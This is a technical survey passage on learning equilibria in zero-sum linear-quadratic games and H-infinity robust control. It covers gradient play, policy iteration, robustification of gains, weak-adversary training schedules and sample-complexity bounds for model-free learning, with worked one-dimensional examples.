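The local guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum. In a general-sum LQ game, each player minimizes its own quadratic cost, and the costs need not be opposites. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied simultaneous gradient steps in such games. They derived conditions under which almost every starting point near the Nash equilibrium leads away from it. When they sampled games at random, up to a quarter met these conditions, and the gains settled into cycles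 instead of converging. Averaging the gains over a cycle did not give the equilibrium either.

Gradient steps can move players away from a Nash equilibrium, even in a game with two numbers and no dynamics. One player chooses x to minimize x²/2 + 2xy, and the other chooses y to minimize y²/2 + 2xy. The point (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by moving alone. But from x = 1 and y = −1, the gradient steps increase x and decrease y, because each player's deviation pushes the other further from the equilibrium.

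In a zero-sum version of the game, one player minimizes x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2 over x and the other maximizes it over y. The interaction is just as strong, but its effects on the two players have opposite signs, so it rotates the pair (x, y) around the equilibrium without pushing it outward. Each player's own curvature pulls the pair inward, so small gradient steps spiral into (0, 0). Alternating best replies still diverge because each round multiplies x by −4.

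The cancellation in the matrix G is the LQ version of this effect. Both players' gradients come from one cost function, with the sign reversed for the maximizing player, so the cross terms in the Jacobian are exact opposites and cancel in the quadratic form. A general-sum game has two cost matrices, and a change in one player's gain generally alters the other player's cost matrix to first order, so the cross terms need not cancel. Mazumdar and colleagues note that zero-sum structure excludes their local obstruction, which agrees with the calculation above. Zero-sum structure does not exclude instability far from the equilibrium.

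### The missing global proof

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues left the global convergence of descent-ascent for future work and said it was unclear which starting conditions the method needs. No global proof for simultaneous or two-timescale gradient play in the infinite-horizon zero-sum LQ game appears to have been published since.

The LQ game is difficult because a single bad update can lead to a policy whose value is undefined. Related results are for games without this difficulty. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) proves that the last iterate converges in a finite number of steps for single-loop methods in which both players use the same type of update. Its games have discounted costs or a fixed number of steps, so with a finite set of states and bounded costs, every policy has a finite value.

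Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances*, do keep the linear dynamics and let all players take gradient steps at once. They avoid the stability problem by giving each player a fixed stabilizing controller. The players learn only corrections based on past disturbances:

uₜ = −Kxₜ + M₀wₜ₋₁ + M₁wₜ₋₂ + …

K stays fixed and the matrices M₀, M₁ and so on are learned. The state is linear in these matrices, apart from a constant term, so a cost that is convex in the state and control is also convex in the matrices. Barakat and colleagues bound each player's regret, which is its extra cost compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, given the actions the other players took. The bound grows as the square root of the number of time steps, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per step goes to zero.

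Low regret for each player does not guarantee that their policies approach an equilibrium. Barakat and colleagues prove that the policies track one only when all players share the same cost, which is the opposite of a zero-sum game. Their assumptions also exclude the disturbance game, because they require each player's cost to be convex, and the adversary's cost, −xᵀQx plus its effort penalty, is concave in the state.

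### Single-loop policy iteration

Policy iteration, a method used in control engineering, also updates both players at once. It first solves for the cost matrix P of the current pair of gains. It then replaces both gains with the solution of the one-step game in which P gives the cost of the next state. In the discrete-time LQ game, this means using the formulas for K\* and L\* with the current P in place of P\*.

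From K = −6.6 and L = 0 in the one-dimensional system, P is 48.06. Our calculation gives the following pairs:

1. (−5.719, 0.919)
2. (−5.504, 0.885)
3. (−5.4957, 0.8834)

The third pair of gains agrees with the equilibrium to four decimal places. The method converges this fast because it is Newton's method for the game's Riccati equation. Unlike gradient play, it has no step size. It computes both players' new gains together in a single loop, so neither player has to find a best reply to a fixed opponent before the next update.

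Wu, Zhu and Su (2026), in *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games*, apply the Newton steps directly to the gains, without solving for P. Their method starts from an "anchor", a fixed pair of gains that stabilizes the system. They prove that each update is well defined at every stabilizing pair and that the method produces the same sequence of gains as simultaneous policy iteration, so the same convergence guarantee applies. Removing P saves computation when the model is unknown. With ten states, one control input and one disturbance, the two policies have 20 unknown entries, and P would add 55.

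A well-defined policy iteration update can turn a stabilizing pair into an unstable one. In the one-dimensional system, the pair K = −3.5 and L = −2.56, which is on the path of the failed alternating run that started from −6.6, is stabilizing but has cost P = −0.77. Policy iteration from this P gives K = 1.09 and L = −0.18, under which the state more than triples at every step. The example is in discrete time, so it does not contradict the continuous-time results.

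*A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) explains why simultaneous updates are difficult in games generally. With one player, the player chooses the best action available, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one in the one-step problem. Repeating this comparison proves that every update improves the policy. When one player maximizes and the other minimizes in the same update, the one-step value can rise or fall, so the proof fails. The paper cites examples by Van der Wal (1978) and Condon (1990) in which this simple form of policy iteration diverges.

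Work on the linear case continues in *Novel single-loop policy iteration for linear zero-sum games* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Automatica*) and *Homotopy-Based Single-Loop Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum Games of Unknown Linear Systems* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2025). A homotopy method solves an easy version of a problem first and gradually changes it into the real one, starting each step from the previous solution.

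## How can training start from a policy that is robust enough?

The double-loop scheme has a convergence guarantee only when it starts from a robustly stabilizing gain, and most of the successful descent-ascent runs also started from one. Engineers usually have only a controller that stabilizes the system without disturbances. Adjusting that controller until its H-infinity norm falls below the attenuation level γ can make it a valid starting point. Alternatively, training can start with an adversary weak enough for the existing controller and strengthen the adversary in stages.

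### Testing a given gain

If the model is known, a semidefinite programming solver can test a gain by searching for a matrix P that satisfies the inequality in the Bounded Real Lemma. In the one-dimensional system, P is a number. Any P between 33.97 and 84.6 works for the equilibrium gain of −5.4957. For K = −4.95, only values between 46.1 and 51.0 work, and for K = −4.6, no value does. With Rw = γ²I, the inequality is linear in both γ² and P, so the solver can also find the norm itself by minimizing γ² while searching for P.

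The usual way to compute the norm is bisection. The program guesses a level g and checks whether the closed loop amplifies a disturbance of any frequency by exactly g. In one dimension, with a = A − BK, such a frequency θ must satisfy

1 + a² − 2a cos θ = C²(Q + RuK²)/g²

For K = −4.6, a level of 1.44 gives cos θ = 0.918, so some frequency has that amplification and the norm is at least 1.44. A level of 2 gives cos θ = 1.010, which is impossible, so no frequency has an amplification of 2. The amplification varies continuously with frequency and is 0.43 for a push that alternates in sign, so it stays below 2 at every frequency. Three more checks, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, place the norm between 1.86 and 1.93. The exact value is 1.908. In larger systems, each check is an eigenvalue problem of twice the state's dimension.

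### Estimating the norm from data

Without a model, the norm has to come from experiments in which the engineer chooses the disturbance, as the adversary does in training. Power iteration finds a damaging disturbance by repetition. For a system with one disturbance and one output, it works as follows:

1. Start the system at rest, apply a disturbance over a fixed number of steps, and record the output.
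2. Reverse the output in time, rescale it to unit energy, and apply it as the next disturbance.
3. Repeat until the ratio of output size to disturbance size stops rising.

Each round strengthens the part of the signal that the loop amplifies most. Systems with several disturbances and outputs need more experiments per round. *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control* (Guo and Hu, 2022) reports that a version for such systems worked quite well in its tests.

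With noise-free measurements, a finite experiment can only underestimate the norm, because the worst disturbance may take longer to build up. In the one-dimensional system, K = −4.9 has a norm of 1.49 and is not robustly stabilizing. But no disturbance within a ten-step experiment gives a ratio above 1.39, so the gain would wrongly pass the test at 1.44. With twenty steps, the ratio can reach 1.46 and the gain fails. An engineer who relies on such estimates should therefore aim for a norm well below γ.

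### Lowering the norm before the game

In their 2020 study of RARL, Zhang and colleagues propose a preliminary training phase called robustification. This phase lowers the norm of T(K), scaled by Rw so that the target is 1, without regard to the game.

1. Raise and lower each entry of K by a small ε, and compute the norm both times. The difference divided by 2ε estimates the slope in that entry.
2. Change K by −α times the estimated slopes, where α is the step size.
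3. Repeat until the norm is below 1, then start the game from the resulting gain.

They tested this on the one-dimensional system, starting from K = −4.6 with α = 0.007 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The scaled norm there is 1.33 and its slope is 1.34, so the first step moves K to about −4.609. We calculate that K passes −4.946, where the norm drops below 1, after about 55 steps. They then ran one-step descent-ascent from the resulting gain, and it quickly reached the equilibrium.

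The example shows that the procedure works, but not that it was necessary, since our earlier run with larger steps approached the equilibrium from K = −4.6 without it. The case with several state variables is stronger evidence of the need for it, because all the tested schemes failed there until the policy was robustified.

Stopping as soon as the norm falls below 1 gives a controller that is barely robust. At K = −4.95, the worst-case cost from x = 1 is 46, compared with 34 at the equilibrium. This controller is good enough for exact updates but leaves little margin for errors in estimated gradients.

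The difference of 10⁻⁸ also requires a very accurate norm. If each computed norm is off by up to 10⁻⁶, the estimated slope can be off by 100. For noisy norms, Zhang and colleagues use random perturbations instead. In its standard two-point form, the method draws a random direction Z of unit length in the space of gains and computes

g = d × [norm at (K + νZ) − norm at (K − νZ)] / (2ν) × Z

where d is the number of entries in K and ν is the size of the perturbation. This takes two norm evaluations per step however many entries K has, while entry-by-entry differences take 2d. The average of g over all directions is the gradient of a smoothed norm, which replaces the value at K by the average over a ball of radius ν. A larger ν makes noise matter less but blurs the norm more. Zhang and colleagues used the two-point method in the case with several state variables.

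They left a theoretical guarantee for robustification to future work. A proof would have to show that the descent cannot stop at a local minimum above the target, that no step makes the system unstable, and that the method still works where the norm has no gradient.

### Why the norm has kinks

The gradient of the norm jumps wherever the worst frequency changes. The one-dimensional system has such a kink at K = −6, where the slope changes from −0.56 just below to 0.26 just above. Guo and Hu point out a second source of kinks in systems with several outputs. Even at a fixed frequency, the amplification depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which can have a kink where two eigenvalues cross.

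K = −6 is the best gain for this norm, but the slope is not close to zero on either side, so a small gradient cannot serve as a stopping rule. A symmetric finite difference at exactly K = −6 gives the average of the two slopes, −0.15, so a descent step would increase K and raise the norm.

The run from −4.6 stops long before it reaches this kink. When K has several entries, kinks can lie along whole valleys in the space of gains, and descent may reach one while the norm is still too high. Gradient steps then jump from one side of the valley to the other and make little progress along it. Zhang and colleagues expected few difficulties because the norm has a gradient almost everywhere. They also cite reports that simple subgradient methods work on most practical problems.

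### What is proved about descending the norm

Guo and Hu showed that every local minimum of the norm is a global minimum when the controller observes the full state. They assume that Q and Ru are positive definite, that some gain stabilizes the system, and that the disturbance can push the state in every direction.

The argument uses a change of variables from classical control theory. The inequality in the Bounded Real Lemma contains products of P and K, so it is not convex in both together. Let γ now stand for any upper bound on the norm, and replace P and K with Y = γP⁻¹ and V = KY. The rewritten inequality is linear in Y, V and γ, so its solutions form a convex set. A straight line through this set connects the current gain to the best one, and γ falls steadily along it. Converting back with K = VY⁻¹ gives a curve of gains along which the norm initially falls, so every gain that is not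 optimal has a direction in which the norm decreases.

At a kink, "stationary" needs a broader definition. Guo and Hu use Clarke's, under which a gain is stationary if some weighted average of the nearby gradients is zero. K = −6 is stationary in this sense because the slopes −0.56 and 0.26 have a weighted average of zero. The function −|x| also meets the definition at x = 0, although it decreases in both directions from that point. Guo and Hu rule out this kind of kink by showing that the norm is "subdifferentially regular", and conclude that every Clarke stationary gain is a global minimum.

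The norm is also coercive under their assumptions, so descent with suitable steps cannot leave the stabilizing set. Coercivity depends on the assumption about the disturbance. For example, if two independent copies of the one-dimensional system each have their own controller and the disturbance reaches only the first copy, the second controller can approach the edge of stability without changing the norm. The game allows such disturbances, so the theorem does not cover every LQ game.

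Guo and Hu use Goldstein's method to find a descent direction near a kink. Let F be the shortest weighted average of the gradients at all gains within a distance δ of K. A step of length δ in the direction −F lowers the norm by at least δ times the length of F. With step lengths proportional to 1/(n + 1), the gains stay stabilizing and the norm converges to its minimum.

This is enough for robustification with exact calculations, because if the minimum is below γ, a sequence that converges to it must fall below γ after finitely many steps. The theorem does not bound the number of steps. For a fixed δ, Guo and Hu do bound the number of steps until F is short, but the norm can still be far from its minimum at that point. The permitted step length also depends on the distance between the unstable region and the set of gains whose norm is no higher than at the start. That distance is 0.82 for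 K = −4.6, but an engineer without a model would not know it.

Finding F exactly is difficult in practice. Gradient sampling, which the control software HIFOO uses, approximates F from gradients at randomly chosen gains near K. It samples more gains than K has entries. Guo and Hu prove that a version of this method also converges to the minimum with probability one. In their simulations, a variant that uses only norm values converged on all eight randomly generated systems with three states. On another three-state system, estimating the norms by power iteration gave results close to those with exact norms when there were enough samples, and worse results with fewer.

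Later work has looked for bounds on the number of steps. *Complexity of Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Structured H∞ Control* (Guo, Keivan and colleagues, 2023) bounds the number of norm evaluations needed by a two-point method. Its problem is harder because the controller must have a prescribed structure and has access to only part of the state. A stationary gain may not be optimal in such problems, so the bound applies to reaching a stationary gain and does not guarantee a norm below γ.

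*Policy Optimization in Robust Control* (Watanabe, Liao and Zheng, 2025) proved that the norm is weakly convex on any convex set of stabilizing gains with bounded norm, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of the squared size of K makes it convex there. For full-state control, the paper also proved a weak form of gradient dominance, which limits how far the norm can be above its minimum when its subgradients are small. It gave a convergence rate for the plain subgradient method, the closest of these methods to what Zhang and colleagues ran. But the rate theorem assumes that every gain the method visits is stabilizing and has a bounded norm, which is part of what a guarantee for robustification would have to prove.

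Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, remove that assumption. Their method divides training into rounds. In each round it minimizes

norm at K′ + m‖K′ − K‖²

over K′, where K is the gain from the previous round. With m large enough, the added term makes this problem strongly convex near K, and two-point estimates with shrinking steps solve it approximately. The early steps are short enough to keep all the gains stabilizing with high probability, without a projection. From any stabilizing start, the method comes within ε of the lowest possible norm after a number of evaluations proportional to d/ε³, apart from a logarithmic factor.

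For robustification, ε is the gap between γ and the lowest possible norm. In the one-dimensional system, this gap is 1.44 − 0.91 = 0.53. Each time lowering γ halves the gap, the bound on the number of evaluations grows about eightfold.

Wang and Tang assume exact norm values, a controllable system and a disturbance that reaches every direction of the state. Their general theorem also requires at least three entries in K, so it does not formally cover the one-dimensional system. The value of m and the lengths of the rounds depend on the norm's steepness and curvature, which an engineer without a model would have to guess. They leave it to future work to combine their method with norm estimates from samples.

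A controller that sees only part of the state may need memory. *Extended convex lifting*, a general form of the change of variables above, covers some of these cases. Zheng, Pai and Tang (2025) introduced it in *Extended Convex Lifting for Policy Optimization of Optimal and Robust Control* to connect policy search with convex reformulations. *On the Global Optimality of Direct Policy Search* (2023) had already extended the analysis of Guo and Hu to controllers with memory. Soleymani and Jaillet (2026), in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, prove that a nearly stationary controller with memory is nearly optimal in continuous time. Their result applies only within certain compact sets of the lifted problem.

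With an exact model and full-state control, the same change of variables turns the search for K into a single semidefinite program. Solving it gives a robustly stabilizing gain whenever one exists, so these descent methods aren't needed.

### Starting with a weak adversary

A gain is robustly stabilizing only relative to an effort penalty. Every stabilizing gain has a finite norm, so it satisfies the condition for a large enough Rw. For K = −4.6, the norm is 1.908, and any Rw above 1.908² = 3.64 is sufficient. Training can therefore begin at Rw = 4 and lower the penalty later:

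1. Choose an Rw for which the current gain is robustly stabilizing.
2. Run the double-loop scheme at this Rw, until it is close to the equilibrium.
3. Lower Rw, but keep its square root above the norm of the new gain.
4. Repeat until Rw reaches the intended value.

Each stage satisfies the starting condition of the double-loop theorem. The equilibrium gain at a given Rw has a norm strictly below the square root of Rw, so Rw can always be lowered further. The table shows how far it can be lowered in the one-dimensional system.

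| Effort penalty Rw | Equilibrium gain K | Norm of T(K) | Next Rw must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −5.35 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| 1.4 | −5.65 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 1.1 | −5.78 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | −5.85 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The intended penalty of 2.0736 is above 1.33, so one preliminary stage is enough. One Gauss-Newton step at Rw = 4 moves the controller from −4.6 to −5.59, which has a norm of 1.04 and is robustly stabilizing for the intended game. Stricter targets need more stages, and the reductions become smaller as Rw approaches 0.8325, below which no controller is robustly stabilizing. The possible reduction at each stage varies continuously with Rw and stays positive above that limit, so finitely many stages reach any target above it, but this argument does not give the number of stages in advance.

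The schedule needs no separate descent on the norm, and each stage also lowers the worst-case cost of the current game. But the engineer still has to know how far Rw can fall, which they can determine by testing the norm before each reduction. Without this test, the first sign that Rw has fallen too far may be an adversary that keeps increasing its gain, and by then the closed loop may already be close to instability.

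In the limit of very large Rw, the adversary does nothing and the first stage is ordinary LQR training, which converges from any stabilizing gain. The resulting LQR gain is a valid start for any Rw above about 1.54 (the square of its norm), including the intended 2.0736. For Rw between 0.8325 and 1.54, training needs either at least one intermediate stage with a weaker adversary or a descent on the norm.

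## How many samples does learning without a model need?

The training schemes described so far compute their gradients from the matrices A, B and C. A learner that doesn't know these matrices has to estimate each gradient from trial runs of the system, called rollouts. For games with a fixed number of steps, the best proven bounds on the number of rollouts grow with the inverse square of the required accuracy, apart from logarithmic factors. Errors in the estimates can also push the controller out of the robustly stabilizing set.

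### Estimating a gradient from costs

Zeroth-order methods, also called derivative-free methods, use only the costs of rollouts. The simplest version is the one-point estimator:

1. Draw a random direction U of unit length in the space of gains.
2. Run the system with the gain K + rU, where r is a small radius, and record the total cost.
3. Multiply the cost by U and by d/r, where d is the number of entries in K.
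4. Repeat this many times and take the average.

The average approaches the gradient of a slightly smoothed cost, but a single rollout gives a very noisy estimate. In the one-dimensional system without an adversary, the gradient at K = −4.6 is 19.3. With r = 0.01, each rollout from x = 1 gives an estimate of either 3,694 or −3,655. Their mean is correct, but reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 3.6 million rollouts, even without disturbances. With r = 0.1, about 37,000 rollouts are enough, but the smoothing then adds a bias of 2 percent.

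The two-point estimator from the descent on the H-infinity norm, which compares K + rU with K − rU, finds the gradient in this example from two rollouts. When random noise also acts on the system, both rollouts must have the same noise. Otherwise, the estimator also divides the difference caused by the noise by 2r, which magnifies it when r is small. Noise can be repeated exactly in a simulator, but not on a real machine exposed to disturbances such as gusts of wind.

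The natural gradient also needs the state correlation matrix Σ, which the learner can estimate by recording the states in further rollouts.

### Why errors are more dangerous than in LQR

In LQR, the cost keeps even a noisy learner away from the edge of stability. In the one-dimensional system, every gain with an LQR cost of at most 54 lies inside the stabilizing interval, at least 0.42 from either end. A learner that stays below this cost can therefore use a radius and step size suited to that fixed margin.

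No such distance exists from K = −6.6, where the worst-case cost is also about 54, because the cost at the upper edge of the robust interval is lower than that.

Even the perturbed gains used in the trials can fall outside the robust set. For example, K = −4.95 is robustly stabilizing, but with r = 0.01, half of the trials use K = −4.94, to which the adversary has no best reply.

With exact gradients, implicit regularization keeps every new gain inside the robust set, however close it comes to the edge. A learner that estimates gradients must choose its radius and batch size (the number of rollouts per gradient estimate) before training, so it needs one margin from the edge that holds for the whole run.

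### A margin for the whole run

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues obtained such a margin for games with a fixed number of steps N. The system matrices may change from step to step, and each player has a separate gain for every step. Random noise enters at each step, so the states vary in every direction throughout the run.

Zhang and colleagues give reasons against sampling the cost of the risk-sensitive problem directly, even though that problem has the same solution as the game and involves no adversary. The logarithm in that cost biases estimates from a finite number of rollouts. The natural gradient would also need a matrix that the learner cannot compute from the states it records. In the game, the learner needs only the ordinary correlation matrix of the states, recorded while the trained adversary acts.

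The learner does not need to know the system matrices, but it needs a simulator that accepts chosen disturbances and returns the cost. Whoever builds the simulator must also know the noise covariance if the game is used to solve the risk-sensitive problem. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic for a wind turbine, because engineers can study past wind data separately from the turbine.

A fixed horizon simplifies the robust set. The cost of any pair of gains is a finite sum, so it cannot diverge. Training can fail only because the adversary can raise the cost without limit by increasing its gain. To rule this out, one computes the worst-case cost matrices backward from the last step,

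Pₜ = Q + KₜᵀRuKₜ + (A − BKₜ)ᵀP̃ₜ₊₁(A − BKₜ)

and checks that Rw − CᵀPₜ₊₁C is positive definite at every step. In the one-dimensional system, this means that each Pₜ₊₁ must stay below 92.16. With K = −4.6 at every step and a final state weight of 1, the backward recursion gives 1, 22.6, 34.0, 43.6, 54.9, 76.2 and 196. The adversary therefore has a best reply in a game of six steps but not in one of seven.

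Let ζ be the smallest eigenvalue of Rw − CᵀPₜ₊₁C over all steps, computed for the starting gains. Zhang and colleagues allow each Pₜ to exceed its starting value by at most

ζ / (2‖C‖²)

in any direction. This can lower the eigenvalue by at most ζ/2, so at least half of the original margin remains. In a five-step version of the example, ζ is 0.84 and the allowance is 18.6. P₁ starts at 54.9 and may rise to 73.6, still well below 92.16.

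The proof must still show that training stays within this allowance. An exact natural gradient step does not increase Pₜ in any direction. An estimated step can increase it, but only slightly if the batch is large. Because the number of steps is fixed in advance, a large enough batch keeps the total increase within the allowance. With probability at least 1 − δ, training then stays within the allowance at every step. The user chooses δ, and the number of rollouts grows only logarithmically in 1/δ.

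The same construction does not work for the endless game. Starting from K = −6.6 in the one-dimensional system, the allowance is 19.0 and the ceiling on P is 73.1. But P is 64.7 at one edge of the robust interval and 48.4 at the other, so the ceiling excludes nothing. At those edges, the Riccati equation stops having a real solution while Rw − C²P is still positive. Zhang and colleagues left open whether derivative-free methods also preserve robustness in the endless game.

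### What the 2021 bounds count

The adversary's inner loop needs on the order of ε₁⁻² rollouts, up to logarithmic factors, where ε₁ is the gap between the cost the adversary achieves and the highest cost it could achieve against the current controller. The number of inner steps grows only logarithmically as ε₁ shrinks, so almost all the growth in rollouts comes from larger batches.

For the controller's outer loop, Zhang and colleagues instead measure accuracy by the squared size of E, averaged over all outer steps, where E is half the natural gradient of the worst-case cost. They require this average to be at most ε₂. The number of outer steps grows as 1/ε₂ and the batch size as ε₂⁻⁴, so the total number of samples grows as ε₂⁻⁵.

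That total leaves out the adversary's rollouts. In the 2021 algorithm, the adversary has to find a new reply to every perturbed controller, not just to the current one. The required inner accuracy ε₁ is proportional to ε₂², so each reply takes on the order of ε₂⁻⁴ rollouts. Multiplying the two counts gives a bound on the order of ε₂⁻⁹, so halving ε₂ multiplies the bound by 512. *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Wu, 2023), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, derives this bound from the 2021 results.

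### From the ninth power to the second

Wu's algorithm keeps the two nested loops but reduces the total number of samples to ε⁻³ with one-point estimates and ε⁻² with two-point estimates, for the same measure of accuracy. *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity* (Wu, Barakat and colleagues, 2023) states the same two rates. It was published in 2025 in the *SIAM Journal on Control and Optimization* as the paper by Wu and colleagues on last-iterate convergence.

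Training the adversary only once per outer step saves the most samples. The gradient of the worst-case cost equals the controller's gradient with the adversary fixed at its best reply, so the learner can perturb K while holding L fixed. This also avoids the problem at K = −4.95, because the method no longer requires each perturbed controller to have a best reply.

The other savings come from a closer analysis of the errors. If η is the step size, one estimated step changes the cost matrix by at most

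P(new) − P(old) ≤ η(c₁r² + c₂ε₁ + c₃V)I − (η/4)EᵀE

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants and V is the squared random error of the estimated natural gradient. The last term is the progress that the step makes. The terms in the first bracket are the smoothing bias, the adversary's remaining error and the sampling noise.

The total increase over T outer steps must stay within a fixed limit, so each error term can be of order 1/T. The radius r can then shrink as 1/√T instead of 1/T, and the adversary's error as 1/T instead of 1/T². With one-point estimates, V is proportional to 1/(r²M) for a batch of M rollouts, so M must grow as T². The adversary also needs on the order of T² rollouts per outer step, so the total over T steps is of order T³. With two-point estimates under the same noise, V no longer grows as r shrinks, so on the order of T rollouts per step are enough for each player, and the total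 is of order T². Since T is proportional to 1/ε, these totals give the ε⁻³ and ε⁻² bounds.

Wu also proved a sample bound of ε⁻² for one-point estimates, where ε is how far the last controller's worst-case cost is above the equilibrium cost. The proof uses gradient dominance, which holds throughout the set of gains within the allowance. As a result, each outer step multiplies the remaining gap by a factor below 1 and adds a small error, so the number of outer steps grows logarithmically in 1/ε.

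| Result | What ε measures | Rollouts, apart from logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, inner loop | adversary's shortfall from its highest possible cost | ε⁻² |
| Zhang and colleagues, outer loop without the adversary's rollouts | average squared size of E | ε⁻⁵ |
| 2021 algorithm, both loops, as derived by Wu | average squared size of E | ε⁻⁹ |
| Wu, one-point | average squared size of E | ε⁻³ |
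| Wu, two-point with the same noise | average squared size of E | ε⁻² |
| Wu, one-point | excess worst-case cost of the last controller | ε⁻² |

The same ε can correspond to different errors in the controller's gain, depending on which quantity it bounds. Near the equilibrium of the infinite-horizon one-dimensional game, K is within about 0.008 of the equilibrium gain when E² is 0.01, but it can be off by about 0.027 when the excess cost is 0.01.

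An engineer cannot work out how many rollouts to run from the exponents alone, because the bounds also contain constants that depend on the system and the starting margin, which are unknown without a model. The batch sizes in the 2021 theorems also grow with the square of the number of gain entries. Zhang and colleagues knew of no lower bound that applies to the outer loop, and Wu lists finding one as future work, so better methods may exist.

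### What the simulations tested

Zhang and colleagues tested a five-step game with three states, three control inputs and three disturbances, in which each player has 45 gain entries. In one version, they estimated the adversary's gradients from a million perturbed rollouts per step and updated the controller exactly. In the other, they estimated the controller's gradients from 500,000 perturbed rollouts per step and computed the adversary's replies from the model. Both versions converged, but no run estimated both players' gradients from samples.

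These runs also started well inside the robust set. The smallest eigenvalue of Rw − CᵀPC, which is about 4.29 at the equilibrium, was 1.87 at the start of the first run and 3.23 at the start of the second. Zhang and colleagues tested a start very close to the edge, with an eigenvalue of 0.02, but only with exact gradients. The simulations therefore don't show how the method performs with noise near the edge, where noise is most dangerous.

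Wu used the same game and did sample both loops. The cost gap fell steadily in a run of about a billion samples. The 2021 algorithm could not complete a single outer step with that number of samples. Its batch sizes require 500,000 perturbed controllers and a million rollouts per adversary step, so even with one adversary step per controller, it would need 500 billion rollouts. If each rollout lasted 0.05 seconds on a real machine, a billion would take about 19 months, not counting resets.

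### Policy iteration with errors

Policy iteration estimates a cost matrix or a pair of gains from data and then takes a Newton step, so it needs few updates. It can also tolerate errors in these updates, as long as the errors stay below a small bound.

The controller-led Gauss-Newton scheme illustrates this in the one-dimensional system. Suppose every update misses the exact new gain by up to 0.1. From K = −6.6, the first update lands between −5.88 and −5.68. From the third update on, the gain stays within about 0.11 of the equilibrium. The errors do not add up because each Newton step removes most of the error left by the previous ones. However, an error of more than about 0.55 near the equilibrium could take the gain past −4.95, where the adversary has no best reply and the next update cannot be computed.

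*A Reinforcement Learning Look at Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui and Jiang, 2022) uses a dual loop whose outer loop approximately solves the game's Riccati equation. According to Wu, its last iterate converges linearly when updates are exact, and the method can be extended to unknown models. The critic-free policy iteration of Wu, Zhu and Su also takes Newton steps, but in continuous time.

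Knowing how much error is tolerable does not give an engineer a sample bound. The amount of data needed to keep errors within that range still has to be worked out, and it depends on the noise and on how much the recorded inputs vary.

### Learning the model online

A learner can also estimate A, B and C directly. In the one-dimensional system without noise, three transitions with sufficiently different states, controls and disturbances determine all three exactly. The one-point estimator needed thousands of rollouts for one gradient because it reduces each rollout to a single cost and ignores the individual transitions.

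Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos (2026), in *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, apply this idea to the endless game with random noise. Their algorithm learns while the system runs, without resetting it:

1. Fit the three matrices to all transitions so far, and compute a confidence set that contains the true matrices with high probability.
2. Move from the previous model towards the new estimate, as far as possible while the model stays in the confidence set and passes three tests. Its Riccati equation must have a stabilizing solution, Rw − CᵀPC must exceed a chosen margin, and the spectral radius of its closed loop must be below 1 by a chosen amount.
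3. Solve the game for this surrogate model and apply the resulting gains, with small random inputs added for both players.
4. Keep these gains until the data have become substantially more informative, as measured by a doubling of a determinant.

Regret measures performance as the total expected cost over T time steps minus T times the value of the game. Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per step goes to zero. This rate comes from the random inputs, which have variance 1/√T and so add a cost of order √T over T steps. Errors in the gains add only about log²T because the cost near the equilibrium depends on the square of the error.

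The proof assumes persistent excitation, meaning that the information in the data grows in proportion to time in every direction. Without the random inputs, this assumption would fail in the one-dimensional system. At the equilibrium, both players react in fixed proportion to the state, so one could learn from each transition only that the state shrinks to 0.359 of its size. Infinitely many combinations of A, B and C would produce the same data.

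This assumption seems to conflict with the random inputs. If their variance is 1/√T and the gains have nearly settled, the information in some directions grows only about as fast as t/√T, not in proportion to t. With this slower growth, the gain errors contribute about √T log²T to the bound. The rate would then stay the same up to logarithmic factors, provided that the other steps of the proof still hold. Wang and colleagues name relaxing or justifying the assumption as future work.

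Regret is also a poor measure of robustness, because a weak adversary can hide a controller's mistakes. In the one-dimensional system, starting from x = 1, the LQR gain of −5.20 gives a cost of 32.2 with no disturbance and 35.5 against the adversary's best reply. For some adversary between these two, the cost equals the game's value of 33.97, although neither player is at the equilibrium.

The three tests apply to the surrogate, not to the true system. Suppose an early surrogate has the correct A and C but B = −0.9 instead of −0.45. Solving its game gives K = −2.67 and L = 0.21. With these gains, the surrogate's state shrinks to a third at every step, but the true state grows by a factor of 1.53. Such a surrogate can pass all three tests if the confidence set is still wide enough to include it.

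Another common way to use a confidence set is optimism, which means acting on the plausible model with the lowest cost. In this game, that could make the problem worse, because a model has a low cost when its control is strong and its disturbance is weak. The gain chosen for such a model would then be weaker than the true system needs.

Wang and colleagues tested their algorithm over 50,000 steps on a system with three states, one control input and one disturbance. The errors in the model and in both gains fell, and the regret divided by √t levelled off. But the matrix A has a spectral radius of about 0.95, so the system is stable even without control, and the algorithm started from a perturbed version of the true model. The test therefore does not show whether the algorithm can keep an unstable system under control while its model is still poor.

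### Which guarantees cover learning on a real system?

Only the analyses by Zhang and colleagues and by Wu guarantee, with high probability, that every updated controller remains robust during training. This guarantee would have limits on a real machine, which would have to withstand disturbances from an adversary trained to do damage over a very large number of rollouts. Two-point estimates would also usually be impossible because the noise cannot be replayed.

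The guarantee also covers only the game's horizon. In the one-dimensional system with K = −3.5, the undisturbed state grows by 12.5 percent per step, yet the controller meets the robustness condition for a four-step game. A controller trained on short rollouts can therefore satisfy the theorem and still be unstable in continuous use.

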